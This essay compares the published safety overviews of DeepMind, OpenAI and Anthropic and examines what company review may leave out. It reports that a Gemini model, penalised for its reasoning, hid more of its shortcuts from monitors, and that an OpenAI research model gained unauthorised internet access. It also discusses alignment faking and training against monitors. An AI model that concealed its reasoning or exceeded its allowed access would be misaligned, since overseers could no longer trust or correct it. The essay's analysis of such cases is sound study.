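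Amanda Carl Pratt oversees 15 staff who handle DeepMind's external communications about AGI, responsibility and policy, according to Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). Pratt said that overselling the technology helps no one and that her team takes care to convey both risks and benefits. There is no evidence that these staff changed DeepMind's overview of its safety work, though at least one of them probably read it.

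An overview may be easier to approve than a paper in that reviewers may find less to cut. It mostly describes research directions that are already public and contains few new results about a current product.

### DeepMind's overview

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AGI from causing harm large enough to affect humanity as a whole. One co-author, Shane Legg, co-founded the company and leads its AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues called their approach exploratory and stressed that it was a research agenda with many open problems.

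The paper divides the dangers into four groups. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment is when the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realizing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organizations and AI systems interact and nobody in particular is at fault.

The overview covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe ones, and structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions. They also postponed work on "novel risks from superintelligence" and did not cover governance, which they wrote is at least as important as the technical work. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz (2025) disputed several of their assumptions but praised their openness about what they were putting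 off.

DeepMind's researchers were also fairly blunt about the state of the science. They wrote in the ten-page summary that nobody had found a good way to remove a dangerous ability from a model entirely, and that interpretability had not yet enabled the uses they hoped for, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned. A company can argue that current models are too weak to cause severe harm, but they warned that this argument "may stop applying soon". Jack Clark, in *Import AI 407*, praised DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, although Anthropic says similar things and benefits when people take them seriously.

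These are all limits of the whole field. The summary describes no failure of Google's own safeguards and no disagreement among its authors. It also gives no test result that would make Google stop training a model. If a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the proposed response is to add security, restrict access and then check that those measures work.

DeepMind announced the overview on April 2, 2025, the same day The Next Web covered the Financial Times report on DeepMind's stricter vetting. The company was willing to publish a long discussion of how its future products might endanger humanity in the same week that its scientists said publishing had become harder. This fits the earlier evidence that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish unfavorable comparisons with rivals. But reviewers may have approved the overview before the stricter rules applied, and with a co-founder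 among its authors, it was probably easier to get approved than most papers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, is much shorter and names no individual authors. OpenAI called it a "current snapshot" of its principles and admitted that it wasn't certain all of them were correct. It gives only a paragraph or so each to misuse, misalignment, and societal disruption, the last of which DeepMind mostly set aside.

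OpenAI was open about one large change of mind. It had once expected AGI to arrive at a single decisive moment, which was why it treated its early model GPT-2 so cautiously. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks releasing each one helps it make the next one safe. It described no failed safeguards of its own, and the research results it mentioned were successes, such as AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws. It conceded that nobody had yet proven that more intelligent AI could help align superintelligence.

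OpenAI came closest to stating a condition for stopping when it discussed a model whose risks were "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It promised to work hard on reducing those risks "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". It said it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had developed instead of the model itself, but it did not list abandoning the model as an option.

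In his October 2024 resignation post, Miles Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he did not think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI also left this out of its overview the following year, though it wrote there that it expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years. Brundage pointed out that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. Even so, if he was right about OpenAI's leaders, they left out something they believed and that readers would have wanted to know.

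Outside reviewers liked the document's openness more than its content. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, strongly disagreed with several assumptions but thought the document was mostly very good. A researcher at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, also welcomed the page and its invitation to critics. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the researcher objected to both OpenAI's strategy and how it communicated that strategy, and found the two objections hard to separate. Company overviews often cause this problem, because a reader who finds a passage too relaxed can't easily tell whether it reflects the company's attitude or only its writing style.

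Anthropic's closest equivalent is *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023. Anthropic said its motto had been "show, don't tell", but it now wanted to set out its strategy because more people had become aware of AI progress. The opening was unusually frank for a company document. Anthropic said it wasn't confident that AI would go well, and acknowledged that nearly everyone who has thought their work might be among the biggest developments in history has been wrong, "often laughably so".

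In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, Matuschak found almost no discussion of incentives. Matuschak argued that the company, its funders and its employees would all have enormous reasons to speed up, so a claim that they wouldn't needs a long justification. Anthropic later addressed one such incentive when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose earlier versions also contained conditions for a pause. A reader looking for Anthropic's views on stopping therefore has to read that separate policy, which the company has revised several times.

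### What the lead author said later

Shah has discussed DeepMind's overview on LessWrong, where authors often say more than they do in papers. In a long exchange collected in *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah mentioned nothing that reviewers had cut. This is weak evidence that they cut nothing important, since someone who still works at Google might not mention such cuts in public.

Shah separated his own opinions from the company's. When a reader asked about a plan for misaligned superintelligence, he answered "personally (not necessarily GDM!)", meaning Google DeepMind. He said his approach might be to repeatedly forecast capabilities and risks and work out how to address them. He made a similar disclaimer at the start of his interview with 80,000 Hours.

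Shah was more optimistic than the overview about controlling superintelligence. He thought the overview's defenses against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises. The overview had argued only that people could oversee AI with "moderately stronger" abilities than their own, even if the method would not work with superintelligence. If reviewers had made the overview more reassuring, it should have been more optimistic than Shah. Perhaps his co-authors were less hopeful, or he became more hopeful later. A lawyer might also have discouraged any suggestion that Google knows how to control superintelligence, in which case review would have made the overview more cautious than its lead author.

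The exchange also shows how easily readers can mistake ordinary wording for evasion. The same reader had thought "novel risks from superintelligence" included misalignment, and urged DeepMind to say loudly and clearly that the company had no plan for it. Shah recalled that the phrase referred to other risks.

Shah almost never calls the document a plan himself. The reason he gave is that the safety community has given the word a special meaning, though a suspicious reader might guess that lawyers had kept DeepMind from using it, since a plan sounds like a promise. He said that someone who claimed DeepMind had no plan would be misleading people but wouldn't be misinformed.

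Shah came closest to explaining what he couldn't write when he discussed a different text, his team's description of itself. A reader had questioned one of its examples, and Shah replied that it was hard to give clean, real examples of internal decisions "in a single sentence in a public blog post". The lack of space and the public audience probably both contributed to the difficulty.

### Explaining the gaps

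An overview may omit a topic because of its chosen scope, a lack of space, real uncertainty, or review. Scope best explains why DeepMind's overview omits structural risks, because the overview states the omission and gives a reason for it. A reviewer may have encouraged that scope, but there is no evidence of this, and a technical team has obvious reasons to write about technical work.

The omission of failures is harder to explain. Lack of space might account for it at OpenAI, but DeepMind's full document is 145 pages long, and one instructive failure would take up half a page. Uncertainty doesn't explain much either, because a company usually knows more about what has already gone wrong than about AGI. Convention may be part of the reason, since research agendas don't normally include incident logs. But failures are also what lawyers and communications staff would most want to remove, and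 what an experienced author wouldn't bother to include in the first draft.

Thirty researchers are very unlikely to agree about everything in a document of that length. Shah and colleagues wrote that they were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI would arrive and found 2030 plausible. That could mean that all 30 were equally unsure, or that half confidently expected AGI by 2030 and the rest thought it was decades away. Coauthors usually settle for wording they can all accept, so the disagreement could be missing even if reviewers changed nothing. A short table of individual forecasts would have been more informative, although it would have publicly linked each forecast to a named Google employee.

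Review seems most likely to matter for stopping conditions. These are missing partly because nobody knows exactly which test result should make a company halt. The companies also deal with dangerous capabilities in separate policies, such as DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. But a specific promise to stop could cost a company billions of dollars, and a safety team has no authority to make it. Mowshowitz argued that Google needs strong commitments before any sudden jump in AI abilities, because people would be under great pressure not to raise the alarm when it came.

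A commenter on *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* noticed that such documents never contain recommendations drastically at odds with racing ahead, and wondered whether to dismiss them as "non-binding PR", while believing that the people who write them do so in good faith. People writing in good faith could produce such documents even if reviewers cut nothing, because researchers who think their employer should stop are less likely to be drafting its overview. Another commenter replied that official documents are still useful because they help governments take seriously some ideas that would otherwise sound like science fiction.

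Reviewers may never have had an independent draft of OpenAI's overview to cut. The passage about unacceptable risks does seem written to avoid limiting what the company could do later. Brundage's remark about readiness is the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed something different from what the company wrote, but it comes from one person who was leaving. Perhaps nobody thought a page of principles was the place for a progress report.

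### Bad news that companies did publish

Several recent disclosures show that reviewers do not remove everything unwelcome. DeepMind's interpretability team announced its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, shortly before the overview appeared. More than a year later, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, again called those results "primarily negative". They still recommended the overview as the best account of the team's vision, but explained that the team, which used to avoid Gemini's immediate problems, now works on them closely with the product teams.

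Shah and Farquhar also told readers what they had not published. Most of the team's work on overseeing stronger AI was then going into experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. The team had not yet published those experiments or most of its work on developing safeguards. Readers don't learn the results, but they know that results probably exist and can ask about them later.

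Google published a more embarrassing example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly and left a larger share of them unmentioned.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This gave readers an example, missing from OpenAI's 2025 overview, of a problem that would make the company stop work. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment in its models, published with six initial reports. A framework is more useful than a single disclosure because outsiders can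 ask why if no more reports appear.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was turning to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This admission is close to the kind of statement about a working safeguard that seems hard to find in the overviews.

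A skeptic can reply that companies still choose which bad news to release and when. In all three of these cases from late 2026, the company had a remedy or a new direction to announce along with the problem. Google used the training error to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI could report that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic had new research priorities. This pattern doesn't prove censorship, since people naturally write about a problem once they know what to do about it. But it would also appear if problems without a remedy, which outsiders most need to hear about, took much longer to get through review.

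Readers also can't easily interpret six reports on misalignment without knowing how many cases OpenAI investigated, just as they can't easily interpret published papers without a list of all the studies run. And a company can report its own bad news inaccurately, as Anthropic did when it summarized its staff survey. These disclosures show that review doesn't block all unwelcome findings, but it may still let through only those a company is ready to discuss.

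### Reading one passage

Readers can check a passage in an overview by asking who signed it, what it commits the company to, which claims rest on private evidence, whether an outsider saw that evidence, and what later disclosures added. A caption in DeepMind's overview is a good passage to check this way. In it, Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system during training but add that "we may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal". If training punishes whatever the monitor catches, the system might learn to hide its bad behavior instead of stopping it.

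Thirty people signed the document, and Google's spokesperson called it the company's position paper, so a reader can fairly attribute the warning to Google as well as to the researchers. But the warning commits Google to very little, because the phrase "may want to avoid" would still be true if the company went on to train against its monitors.

The caption describes what could happen and why, without relying on private evidence. Another researcher can judge the argument or test it on a different model, so it doesn't matter much that readers have no outside evaluator's report on this point. The lack of one would matter a great deal if the caption claimed that Google's monitors catch most bad behavior at the company.

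Google's October 2026 account of the training error included measured results, which the caption lacked. Penalizing a model's written reasoning is closely related to training against a monitor that reads it, and the results matched the paper's concern. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which could have been mistaken for an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The numbers come from inside Google, so an outsider would need access to the training run to check them. Google also replaced "may want to avoid" with a statement that it doesn't currently penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An evaluator with access could show that statement to be false, which wasn't possible with the caption.
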